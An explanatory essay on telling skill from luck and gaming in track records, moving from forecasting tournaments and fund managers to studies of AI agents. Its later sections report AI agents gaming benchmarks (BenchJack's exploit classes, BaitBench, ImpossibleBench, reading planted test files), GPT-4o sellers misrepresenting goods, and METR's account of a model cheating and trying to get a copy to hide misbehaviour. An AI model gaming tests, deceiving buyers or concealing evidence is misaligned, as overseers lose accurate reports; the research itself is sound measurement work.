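It takes about 350 questions to distinguish an advantage of 0.02 from luck, and about 1,400 for an advantage of 0.01. For comparison, someone who knew the true probabilities would have an advantage of 0.0225 over a market that was always 15 percentage points off.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov built the forecasting platform they analyse, and their results come from a simulation. Three artificial agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities, with some noise. After 350 questions, the agents were 0.003 to 0.005 ahead of the market, but none of these leads was statistically significant.

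### When the best forecaster never wins

In a large tournament, an accurate forecaster may have almost no chance of finishing first, even if they would probably beat any given rival. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants who each answered 100 questions, ten at each true probability of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The contestants' errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points, and on each question a contestant was equally likely to err upwards or downwards. A contestant with no error had an 87% chance of beating one who was 10 points off. But the tournament winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best forecasters never won.

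The best contestants never won because they all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, as if they were a single contestant. Contestants who were 10 points off did slightly worse on average, but their forecasts varied much more. There were so many of them that a few happened to err towards the actual outcome on most questions.

The arithmetic is simplest when every event has an even chance. If a contestant's error is $\varepsilon$ and her luck is $k$ standard deviations better than average, her total penalty after 100 questions is

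$$25 + 100\varepsilon^2 - 10k\varepsilon$$

A perfect forecaster always scores 25. A contestant whose luck is $k$ standard deviations better than average gets the lowest total with a forecast error of $\varepsilon = k/20$, or 10 percentage points for $k = 2$ and 15 for $k = 3$. Aldous estimates that a total of about 23 would win in a field of 300. A contestant whose forecasts are off by either 10 or 20 percentage points reaches 23 with luck of three standard deviations.

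If the true probability of an event is 50%, a forecaster who says 60% gains almost as much when the event happens as he loses when it doesn't. Aldous contrasts this with sport, where a mistake nearly always hurts the player.

The effect weakened when Aldous repeated the simulation with the smallest error raised to 5, 10 and 15 points, so that nobody was close to perfect. More accurate contestants then became more likely to win, although the winners were still less concentrated among the very best than one might expect. His model treats errors as independent across questions and contestants, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction. The simulation therefore doesn't show how often a mediocre forecaster wins a real tournament. Aldous concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only if the better forecasters are not reliably close to the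 true probabilities.

### From a record to an estimate

Users of a score often need an estimate of how well someone will do next time. The usual method is *shrinkage*, which pulls a record towards the average of the group it came from:

$$\text{estimate} = \mu + R\,(x - \mu), \qquad R = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Here $x$ is the agent's record, $\mu$ is the group's average and $n$ is the number of trials. The standard deviation of true ability within the group is $\tau$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance due to luck in a single trial. The *reliability* $R$ is the share of the variation between records that comes from real differences in ability.

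Suppose Mira predicts whether share prices will rise or fall and is right 32 times out of 50, or 64% of the time. Analysts like her are right 50% of the time on average, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A single right-or-wrong trial at even odds has a variance of 0.25, so

$$R = \frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2 + 0.25/50} = \frac{0.0025}{0.0075} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The best estimate of Mira's true success rate is therefore $50\% + \frac{1}{3}\times 14\%$, or about 54.7%, so two thirds of her apparent advantage is probably luck. Her record would still be statistically significant by a standard test, because someone who guessed at random would get at least 32 right only 3% of the time.

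| Number of trials | Reliability | Estimate after a 64% record |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 54.7% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 57.0% |
| 400 | 0.80 | 61.2% |
| 900 | 0.90 | 62.6% |

If abilities are roughly normally distributed, the remaining uncertainty about Mira's ability after 50 trials has a standard deviation of about 4 points. Given her record, there is an 87% chance that she is better than the average analyst.

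Anyone with the whole group's records can estimate $\tau$. Luck alone gives a record of 50 trials a standard deviation of 7.1 points. If the analysts' actual records have a standard deviation of 8.7 points, their true success rates have a standard deviation of about 5 points, because $8.7^2 - 7.1^2 \approx 5^2$. The estimate for any one analyst depends heavily on the choice of group. If true success rates varied by 10 points instead of 5, the same record would imply a true success rate of about 59.3%. Shrinkage can also be too severe for the few real experts in a group made up mostly of guessers, because it treats an expert's record as if it came from a lucky guesser.

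Analysts with a record of 64% will on average get about 54.7% on their next 50 predictions. This is *regression to the mean*, and it happens even if nobody's ability changes. A manager who hired all of them might mistake this drop for complacency, and one who sent the worst analysts on a training course might wrongly credit the course for their improvement.

### The best of many

Choosing the best of many records also selects for good luck, as with the system whose owner published the best of its ten tests. When luck is normally distributed, the best of ten equally skilled entrants scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The following figures are for entrants who guess at random on 50 even-odds questions.

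| Number of entrants | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations | Average record of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 61% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 73% |

There is a 28% chance that at least one of ten guessers will match or beat Mira's 64%, so Alice needs a stricter test if she hires the best of ten than if she had picked one analyst beforehand. The same applies to a tournament with hundreds of contestants, where the winner's lead is weaker evidence of skill than the same lead between two forecasters chosen in advance.

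If the ten entrants are different people and Alice has the right figures for the group, shrinkage already allows for the winner being the best of ten, so she doesn't need to shrink the estimate again. With abilities that vary by 5 points, the best of ten will have a record of about 63% on average, and the formula correctly puts the winner's ability at about 54%.

Alice does need to adjust for selection if one analyst made ten attempts and showed her only the best, as a laboratory might do with variants of a model. The formula treats the record as 50 ordinary trials, when it is the luckiest of ten such records. If Alice can get all ten, she should use their average, which has the reliability of 500 trials. If she can't, she at least needs to know how many there were.

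### How many years does a fund manager need?

Investors often judge a fund by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Bailey and López de Prado (2012), in *The Sharpe Ratio Efficient Frontier*, calculate the *minimum track record length*, which is how long a record must be before an observed ratio $S$ is convincingly above a benchmark $S^*$:

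$$n = 1 + \left[1 - \gamma_3 S + \frac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}S^2\right]\left(\frac{z}{S - S^*}\right)^2$$

If $S$ is a monthly ratio, $n$ is measured in months. For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.645. The skewness $\gamma_3$ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis $\gamma_4$ is high when extreme returns are common. Normally distributed returns have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

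The table gives the number of years of monthly returns needed to show that the true ratio is above zero.

| Annual Sharpe ratio | Normal returns | Skewness −2, kurtosis 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.0 years | 14.5 years |
| 1.0 | 2.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 2.0 | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |

Investors can apply the same formula to a fund's return above a stock index. If a manager beats the index by an average of 1 percentage point a year, and her results typically deviate from that average by 5 points, her annual ratio is 0.2. She would need a track record of about 68 years, and even then she would have only about an even chance of passing, because her observed ratio is as likely to fall below 0.2 as above it.

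The correction for skewness relies on losses that have already happened, so it gives no protection against managers who fake returns by selling insurance.

### When results are not independent

All these figures count independent results, and real records usually contain fewer of them than they seem to. Suppose $n$ results fall into groups of $m$, and any two results in the same group have a correlation of $\rho$. The average is then only as precise as the average of

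$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. If 100 forecasts come in ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they are worth about 18 independent ones. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.05, the effective number never exceeds 20, however long the record.

When two forecasters are compared, the correlation that matters is between the gaps in their scores on different questions. Suppose ten questions all depend on one election. If Carol is more optimistic than Bob about the same party on all ten, she will probably outscore him on most of them or score worse on most of them. If they disagree in different directions on different questions, the election will help her on some and hurt her on others, and the gaps may be nearly independent.

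In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven language models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Each model forecast each match at three times, with and without web search, and with two kinds of prompt, giving twelve forecasts per match and 1,248 per model. But a surprise result makes all twelve forecasts for that match score badly. If scores for the same match had a correlation of 0.9, the 1,248 forecasts would provide about as much information as 114 independent ones. Schröder and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the forecasts' scores for each match and treating the match as the unit of analysis.

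The seven models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.506 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.546 for Mistral Large 2512. These scores add up the squared errors for win, draw and loss, so a forecast of one third for each would score 0.667. None of the 21 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without a correction, about one of the 21 pairs would pass a 5% test by luck even if all the models were equally good.

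GPT-5.5's lead over Mistral came closest to significance, with a corrected $p$-value of 0.055. The correction multiplies the smallest $p$-value by 21, so the uncorrected value was about 0.003. Someone who had planned to compare only those two models would have had fairly strong evidence that GPT-5.5 was better. Gemini's lead over Mistral was larger than GPT-5.5's (0.040 compared with about 0.029) but less significant. This can happen if Gemini's forecasts differed from Mistral's more than GPT-5.5's did, because luck affects a comparison more when the forecasts are further apart.

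The 104 matches were too few to rank the models, so the results do not show that the models are equally good. There were enough matches to detect a benefit from web search, which lowered the average Brier score by 0.023 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.040). That comparison averaged over all seven models, which removed some of the noise. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94, and combining their forecasts beat the average model by only 0.005.

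### Forecasters who were tested again

These calculations depend on assumptions about luck, so it helps to check them against a second record. Good luck in one year doesn't make good luck in the next more likely, so if the best performers stay ahead on new questions, their success was probably not all luck.

The best-known test of whether a short track record reflects luck or ability comes from the Good Judgment Project. Its organisers chose superforecasters by their rank at the end of a season of about nine months and over 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, 2023). Aldous thought this method deserved scrutiny, since a high rank might reflect luck. If it did, the superforecasters' accuracy should have fallen back towards the average. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues, who ran the project, reported in *Identifying and Cultivating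 Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that this did not happen in either of the next two years. The superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions on many topics.

But the organisers had also put the superforecasters, the top 2% from the first year, together in elite teams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that these teams were more likely than other groups to share news and question one another. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, lists the teams among the causes of the project's success, along with talent-spotting, training and better ways of combining forecasts. The 2015 paper itself describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created." The benefits of teamwork may therefore have hidden some regression to the mean.

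The results for all forecasters are less affected by the elite teams. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which takes its figures from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, gives a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and the next. If ability is stable and the two years are equally informative, this correlation equals the reliability $R$ of a one-year record. We would then expect a forecaster who was two standard deviations better than average in one year to be 1.3 standard deviations better in the next. A record would have to cover nearly five years to reach a reliability of 0.9.

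AI Impacts also reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. With a correlation of 0.65 and normally distributed scores, only about 27% of the top 2% in one year would be in the top 2% the next. Teamwork and extra motivation may explain some of the difference, and the organisers may have used a different standard for keeping the title than for winning it.

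Forecasters' traits and habits provide further evidence of stable ability. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report on 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Skill was "surprisingly consistent over time", and accuracy was related to cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Luck alone would not normally make people who do well on reasoning tests more accurate. Training, teamwork, time spent thinking and frequent updating also predicted accuracy, so the consistency probably came partly from effort and working conditions, as well as from talent.

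*Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes a much smaller project, which ran two tournaments about COVID-19 for public health practitioners in England. Seventeen people took part in the first, and nine of them took part in the second. Their results in the two tournaments showed minimal correlation. But with only nine people, a correlation near zero could occur even if the true value were 0.65, so this is weak evidence against the larger project's results.

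### The dispute over fund managers

Evidence that fund managers have stable ability is more contested, partly because economists disagree about what a skilled manager's record should look like. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied actively managed US share funds from 1984 to 2006. They measured each fund's *alpha*, its average return beyond what its exposure to common sources of risk would explain. With thousands of funds, some would have a high alpha by luck alone, so they needed to know how high the best alphas would be if no manager had skill.

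They created such a world by subtracting each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, so that every fund had a true alpha of zero. They then drew months at random to make 10,000 simulated histories, using the same months for all funds in each draw because funds tend to rise and fall together. They compared the simulated spread of results with the real one.

After costs, few funds seemed skilled enough to cover what they charged, and even the best did about as well as would be expected from luck. Before costs, both the best and the worst funds had more extreme results than luck could explain. Fama and French estimated that true alpha before costs had a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year.

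This is small compared with the luck in a typical record. Suppose a fund has beaten its benchmark by 4 points a year before costs for ten years, and luck moves its return by 5 points in a typical year. The luck in its ten-year average has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the record's reliability is

$$\frac{1.25^2}{1.25^2 + 5^2/10} \approx 0.38$$

If the average fund's alpha before costs is zero, the best estimate of this fund's true alpha is about 1.5 points. Annual costs of 1 point would leave investors with half a point.

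Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, argue that alpha, a fund's percentage return above its benchmark, is the wrong measure of skill. Investors put more money into a successful fund, and a larger fund has more trouble finding good investments, so its alpha falls even if its manager is as good as before. They instead multiply a fund's alpha before fees by the amount of money it manages. By this measure, a manager who beats the benchmark by 2% with $100 million adds $2 million a year, while one who beats it by 0.5% with $10 billion adds $50 million.

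Berk and van Binsbergen found that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year and that differences between funds persisted for as long as ten years. They compared funds with index funds that investors could have bought, whereas Fama and French used theoretical portfolios that ignore trading costs.

The two findings can both be true. If investors recognise skill and keep adding money until a fund offers them no further advantage, skilled managers will earn high fees while their investors get ordinary returns. Past returns would then be a poor guide to choosing a fund, even though some managers are more skilled. Forecasting tournaments don't have this problem, because a superforecaster's questions get no harder when more people trust her answers.

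## Experiments in which score and quality are separated on purpose

A longer record reduces the effect of luck but not of gaming, and in most records nobody knows how many points came from gaming. Researchers can measure gaming by designing tests for which they know in advance what honest work would score. They mostly run these experiments on AI systems, which can attempt a task hundreds of times and leave a full log of what they did.

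### Near-perfect scores for no work

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular benchmarks to see how high an AI system could score without doing any of the tasks. The benchmarks test language models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser, and the tasks include fixing bugs, navigating websites and operating a desktop computer.

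Their auditing tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) through three steps. The agent works out how the benchmark computes its scores, lists the weaknesses it finds, and then builds an exploit and improves it until it works on as many tasks as possible. The exploit must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it scored below 90%.

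BenchJack recorded 219 flaws, which fall into eight classes.

- **Poor isolation:** the agent works in the same environment as the scoring program and can interfere with it.
- **Exposed answers:** the agent can reach the reference solution.
- **Unsafe execution:** the scoring program runs material that the agent supplied.
- **Persuadable judges:** a language model marks the work, and text inside the work can sway its verdict.
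- **Loose matching:** the scorer looks for certain words, which a wrong answer can also contain.
- **Gaps in the scoring logic:** an agent can earn full marks by meeting an easier condition than the task itself.
- **Misplaced trust:** the scorer accepts evidence, such as a report of test results, that the agent could have altered.
- **Excessive permissions:** the agent has more access than the task requires.

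The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how easily an agent can game it. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task. Poor isolation and misplaced trust did the most damage because they let one exploit fake the results of nearly all the tasks.

BenchJack was designed to cheat, so its results show how much of a score an agent could fake rather than how often real agents cheat. But some real scores have included copied answers. The developers of the model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the software's stored history. If those answers counted as failures, its score would be about 61%.

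Repairs worked well only on benchmarks with a sound basic design. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch each benchmark, and the original exploits then almost always failed. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions, it found new exploits, and only four patches had cut BenchJack's success rate by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. If the agent and the scorer run in the same process, a patch cannot separate them, so the benchmark needs a redesign.

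On the four sounder benchmarks, three rounds of patching and renewed attack reduced the share of tasks that BenchJack could fake to below 10%, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. The zeros mean only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and a more capable attacker might still find one.

### A shortcut that agents can ignore

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents choose to cheat when they could do honest work instead. The agent gets a table of training data and a public test set, and has to write a program that predicts a target from 50 numbers in each row. It can score its program on the public test set as often as it likes, and it aims for the best public score. Each task contains a shortcut that raises this score but fails on the researchers' held-out test set.

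In the first of the three tasks, many rows come from the same source, such as one customer. The target for a row from customer $e$ is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ stands for the 50 numbers in the row and $\beta$ for their weights, which the agent can learn. The offset $b_e$ is specific to the customer and unrelated to $x$. Each customer appears in four training rows and one public test row, so the agent can also estimate the offset by averaging the customer's earlier targets. The held-out set contains only new customers, whose offsets nobody could know.

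Prasad and colleagues designed the target so that the learnable part accounts for 40% of its variance, the offset for another 40%, and noise for the remaining 20%. We can use these shares to calculate the typical error of three ideal programs, in standard deviations of the target.

| Program | Public error | Held-out error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the weights | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Looks up the customer, or guesses the average if the customer is new | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
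| Looks up the customer, or uses the learned weights if the customer is new | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The second task has no customer names, but every public test row has four near-copies in the training data with the same target. A program that finds the copies can predict the public targets perfectly. In the third task, the targets are coin flips, so without cheating, no program can average better than 50% accuracy. The correct response is to report that there is nothing to learn.

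Seven agents each attempted 180 versions of these tasks, with 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows of data. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then checked each final program for reward hacking. On average, they flagged 57.1% of runs. The rate was 82.5% on the customer task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. But more than half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments. Among the Kimi runs that recorded some, the rate was 46.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 50%.

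Half of the runs had no rule against these shortcuts. Their instructions told the agent to get the lowest error and not to use the public test answers directly, but did not bar it from looking up a customer, which a company forecasting sales to its existing customers would want a program to do. The other half are better evidence of cheating, because their instructions said that a gain from leakage, duplication or overlapping customers would not count as a success. The rate in those runs was 54.0%, only 6.2 percentage points lower than without the rule.

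### What the gap measures

The gap between the public and held-out scores directly measures how far the public score is inflated. In the earlier equation, both scores contain the same true quality, so subtracting the held-out score from the public score leaves gaming plus the difference in luck between the two tests.

In the two tasks with numerical targets, programs that the judges labelled as reward hacking had a median gap of 1.005 in their typical error, compared with 0.012 for the rest. On the coin flips, the gap in accuracy was 25 percentage points for the labelled programs and half a point for the rest. Even among the numerical programs that the judges cleared, 72% did slightly worse on the held-out data, as one would expect if agents kept whichever program had been luckiest on the public test.

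Luck alone can produce a large gap between score and quality on a small test. In the smallest version of the coin-flip task, the public test has 20 rows. An agent that tries 50 unrelated programs and keeps the best can expect to get about 75% of the rows right. With 20,000 rows, the best of 50 would average about 50.8%. This may help explain why the overall rate of reward hacking fell from 70.7% with the smallest data sets to 47.9% with the largest. Prasad and colleagues suggest another reason, that more data makes the honest signal easier to learn.

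A gap does not show how much quality the user has lost. The third program in the table has an inflated public score but predicts new customers as well as an honest program does. Narrow preparation that breaks no rule can also produce a gap, so a gap alone does not prove misconduct.

The judges' labels are not independent evidence that the gap detects gaming, because the judges saw the held-out scores and were instructed to label a program as reward hacking if it showed the expected gap. Prasad and colleagues therefore describe the match between labels and gaps as a check on coherence. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but they saw the same scores. Humans labelled 31 runs, mostly hard-to-classify ones. On the 25 with clear labels, each judge agreed with the human 19 times.

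### Telling agents not to cheat

The effect of the rule against shortcuts varied a lot between agents. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 8.9, while the other five showed no statistically significant change. In a smaller follow-up, the agents also had to label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure. Among runs that recorded at least one experiment, the rate was 56.3% with this requirement and 55.6% without it.

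Agents often described the shortcut in their own notes. In 59% of the 681 runs that both judges called reward hacking, the agent either identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. The rule made agents more likely to admit the problem even when they went ahead. In matched pairs where both runs were reward hacking, agents called their method invalid in 9.7% of runs without the rule and 26.5% of runs with it. A user would have had to read the notes to be warned, because the public score did not show the problem.

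Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found in *ImpossibleBench* that instructions could have a much larger effect. They avoided the need for judges by creating tasks that no honest agent can pass. They took existing coding tasks, each with a written description and a set of tests, and changed the tests to contradict the description. For example, the description might imply that the answer is 2 while a test requires 3. They told agents to follow the description, so any agent that passed the tests had broken the instructions.

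OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks when the researchers had changed one expected answer in a SWE-bench task, and 54% when they had instead added a test that contradicted an existing one. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed answer.

On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt. A strict prompt, which told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, cut that to 1%. The same change reduced the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85% to 33%. But on the larger SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

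On those larger tasks, letting agents end the task by asking for human help was more effective. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

ImpossibleBench measures what an agent does when honest work is certain to fail. An agent that can solve an ordinary task has less reason to cheat, so GPT-5's 76% rate on impossible tasks does not mean that 76% of its ordinary passes are fake. BaitBench covers tasks where honest work would earn a lower score than cheating.

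### Newer models and other kinds of bait

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 89 command-line tasks. They put a folder with each task's solution and tests where the agent could find it, and used software to record each time the agent opened a file in it. This method reliably shows which agents opened the planted files, but it misses any other kind of cheating.

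With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks. The rate fell to 15.9% with an instruction to avoid solving tasks in unintended ways, to 5.7% when the prompt mentioned an information leak, and to zero with an instruction not to open solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less responsive. Its rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the vaguest warning, and was still 16.3% with an instruction not to read that particular folder. Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic, since a test designer cannot name a flaw she doesn't know about.

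Opening the files was not always deceptive. A note in the folder, as printed in the paper, explains what the files are for but does not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. Its score on that task would still overstate what it could do unaided.

The results also depend heavily on the kind of bait, so a model has no single rate of reward hacking that one test could measure. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other tests of reward hacking. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. Among these four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

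Agents also look for answers that nobody has planted. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, 20 hard tasks from large software projects, after removing any trace of the official fixes and blocking the internet. Nearly every model still searched for a fix or the hidden tests, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui thinks the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked the answers, but the experiment did not test that explanation. He chose tasks hard enough to provoke such searches, and some of what he counts as a search, such as listing the installed software, could be ordinary troubleshooting.

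Experiments with planted shortcuts can show whether an agent will cheat under particular conditions, and whether a different prompt or a better-designed test would reduce the cheating. They cannot measure how often it cheats in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often it comes across a shortcut. An agent that takes 57% of the shortcuts it finds will cheat on about 1% of its tasks if it finds a shortcut in 2% of them, and on more than a quarter if it finds one in half of them.

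The researchers also choose tasks on which agents are likely to cheat. Before building BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues asked five agents to improve the training of a small language model. They saw no cheating, even when they told the agents that funding depended on the result or set unreachable targets. They concluded that such an open-ended task always leaves an agent something legitimate to try, and chose smaller tasks for the main experiment.

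### Sellers who know what they are selling

Agents can also misrepresent the quality of their goods. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built a simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, in which GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. Sellers knew whether a product was high or low quality, but buyers found out only after paying. High-quality products cost $4 to make and low-quality products cost $2. A product sold for $8 if advertised as high quality and $3 if advertised as low quality.

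In one version of the market, buyers can only rate the seller, while in the other, a seller can also attach a warranty. If a buyer pays $1 to challenge a false claim of high quality, the seller pays the buyer $8.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $6 | −$4 |
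| The same with a warranty, after a challenge | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a false claim with probability $p$, cheating under a warranty earns the seller $6 - 8p$ dollars on average. When $p$ is more than 1/4, this is less than the 4 dollars earned from an honest high-quality sale.

Over five runs of each version, deceptive sales averaged 45.8 per run with ratings alone and 14.0 with warranties, or about 13% and 3% of sales. With warranties, buyers' total gains nearly doubled and sellers' profits rose by about a third. The number of deceptive sales varied a lot between runs, but the difference between the two averages is about three times its standard error.

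The experiment does not show whether ratings can keep sellers honest, because buyers bought every product on offer, whatever the seller's rating. A seller who spent the whole $18 budget on nine low-quality products and advertised them as high quality could have earned $54 a round, compared with $16 from four high-quality products advertised honestly. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that sellers who cared only about profit would have cheated every time. But GPT-4o was honest in about 87% of sales, perhaps because it was told that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

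Payoffs alone don't explain the effect of warranties either. Warranties were optional, so a seller could have skipped the warranty, cheated, still sold every product and kept the full $6. The sellers may have responded to the penalties described in their instructions, or they may have expected buyers to avoid products without a warranty.

Lei and colleagues also tested markets in which sellers could exchange messages, and began each with a message about rising fees, a price war or debt. With ratings alone, there were 7 to 10 deceptive sales per run, far fewer than in the original market. Warranties nearly eliminated deception in the markets with rising fees or debt, but made little difference in the price war (8.0 deceptive sales compared with 9.8).

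When asked to imagine that the market was about to close, the sellers always said they would switch to low-quality goods. This resembles the opportunist who cheats on his last deal, but the question was hypothetical, and the sellers were not asked whether they would advertise the goods as high quality. The simulation also leaves out fake reviews and other manipulation of live rankings.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

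GPT-5.6 Sol cheated a lot when METR measured its time horizon in June 2026, even though METR had not planted any shortcuts. As a result, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a news article, notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

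Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if we discard the five attempts that involved cheating. If the model could have solved two of those five honestly, its true success rate is 50%, which none of the three methods gives.

Counting cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate of what the model can do honestly, provided that the testers catch every case. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that those tasks are as easy for the model as the rest. Gui found more cheating on harder tasks, as did Roth and colleagues. If GPT-5.6 Sol behaved the same way, discarding those attempts would have removed evidence about the tasks it was least able to solve. Testers can find out what it could have done on those tasks only by running them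 again with the shortcut closed.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. By this definition, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard software for running agents. METR adds that the rate can also depend on METR's own prompts and the wording of the tasks, as it did in the experiments with planted shortcuts.

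METR received confidential information from OpenAI and needed its approval to publish the report. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far less misconduct, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. According to METR, outside testers need deep access to the developer's internal systems to rule out that a model has learned to hide its misconduct.

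## Field studies of public rankings and reputation registries

Researchers studying a ranking in public use must infer whether anyone gamed it using only votes, scores and accounts, whereas in controlled experiments they know where the shortcuts are because they planted them or built the exploits themselves. Two systems have enough public data to attempt this inference: a website where people vote on language models' answers, and a registry where AI agents rate one another.

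### Private entries in a public ranking

Users of Chatbot Arena, now named Arena, compare two answers to the same prompt from unnamed language models and vote on which is better. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into Bradley-Terry scores on the scale used in chess, where a player 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time. A high rank brings a developer publicity, users and investment.

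Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers entered several unreleased versions of a model under code names, saw how each one scored, and published only the version they preferred. In a sample of votes from January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

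The paper uses a simulation to estimate how much testing several versions raises the best score, because the private scores were unavailable. Its summary of findings reports that testing ten versions raises the expected best score by about 100 points, but its main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. These results can't both come from the same simulation, because the expected best score rises with the number of versions. If the scores are normally distributed, a gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions, and a gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires about 27.

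Singh and colleagues also tested the live site by entering two identical copies of a model from Cohere, without telling LMArena that they were the same. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary luck. But a developer who may keep the higher score still benefits, because with this margin of error the better of two identical copies will score about 6 points too high on average.

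They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is slightly more than two standard errors, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

### Luck or a better model?

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the versions differ, and that Singh and colleagues chose this difference arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation of identical versions gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports this. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions should score about 14 points too high.

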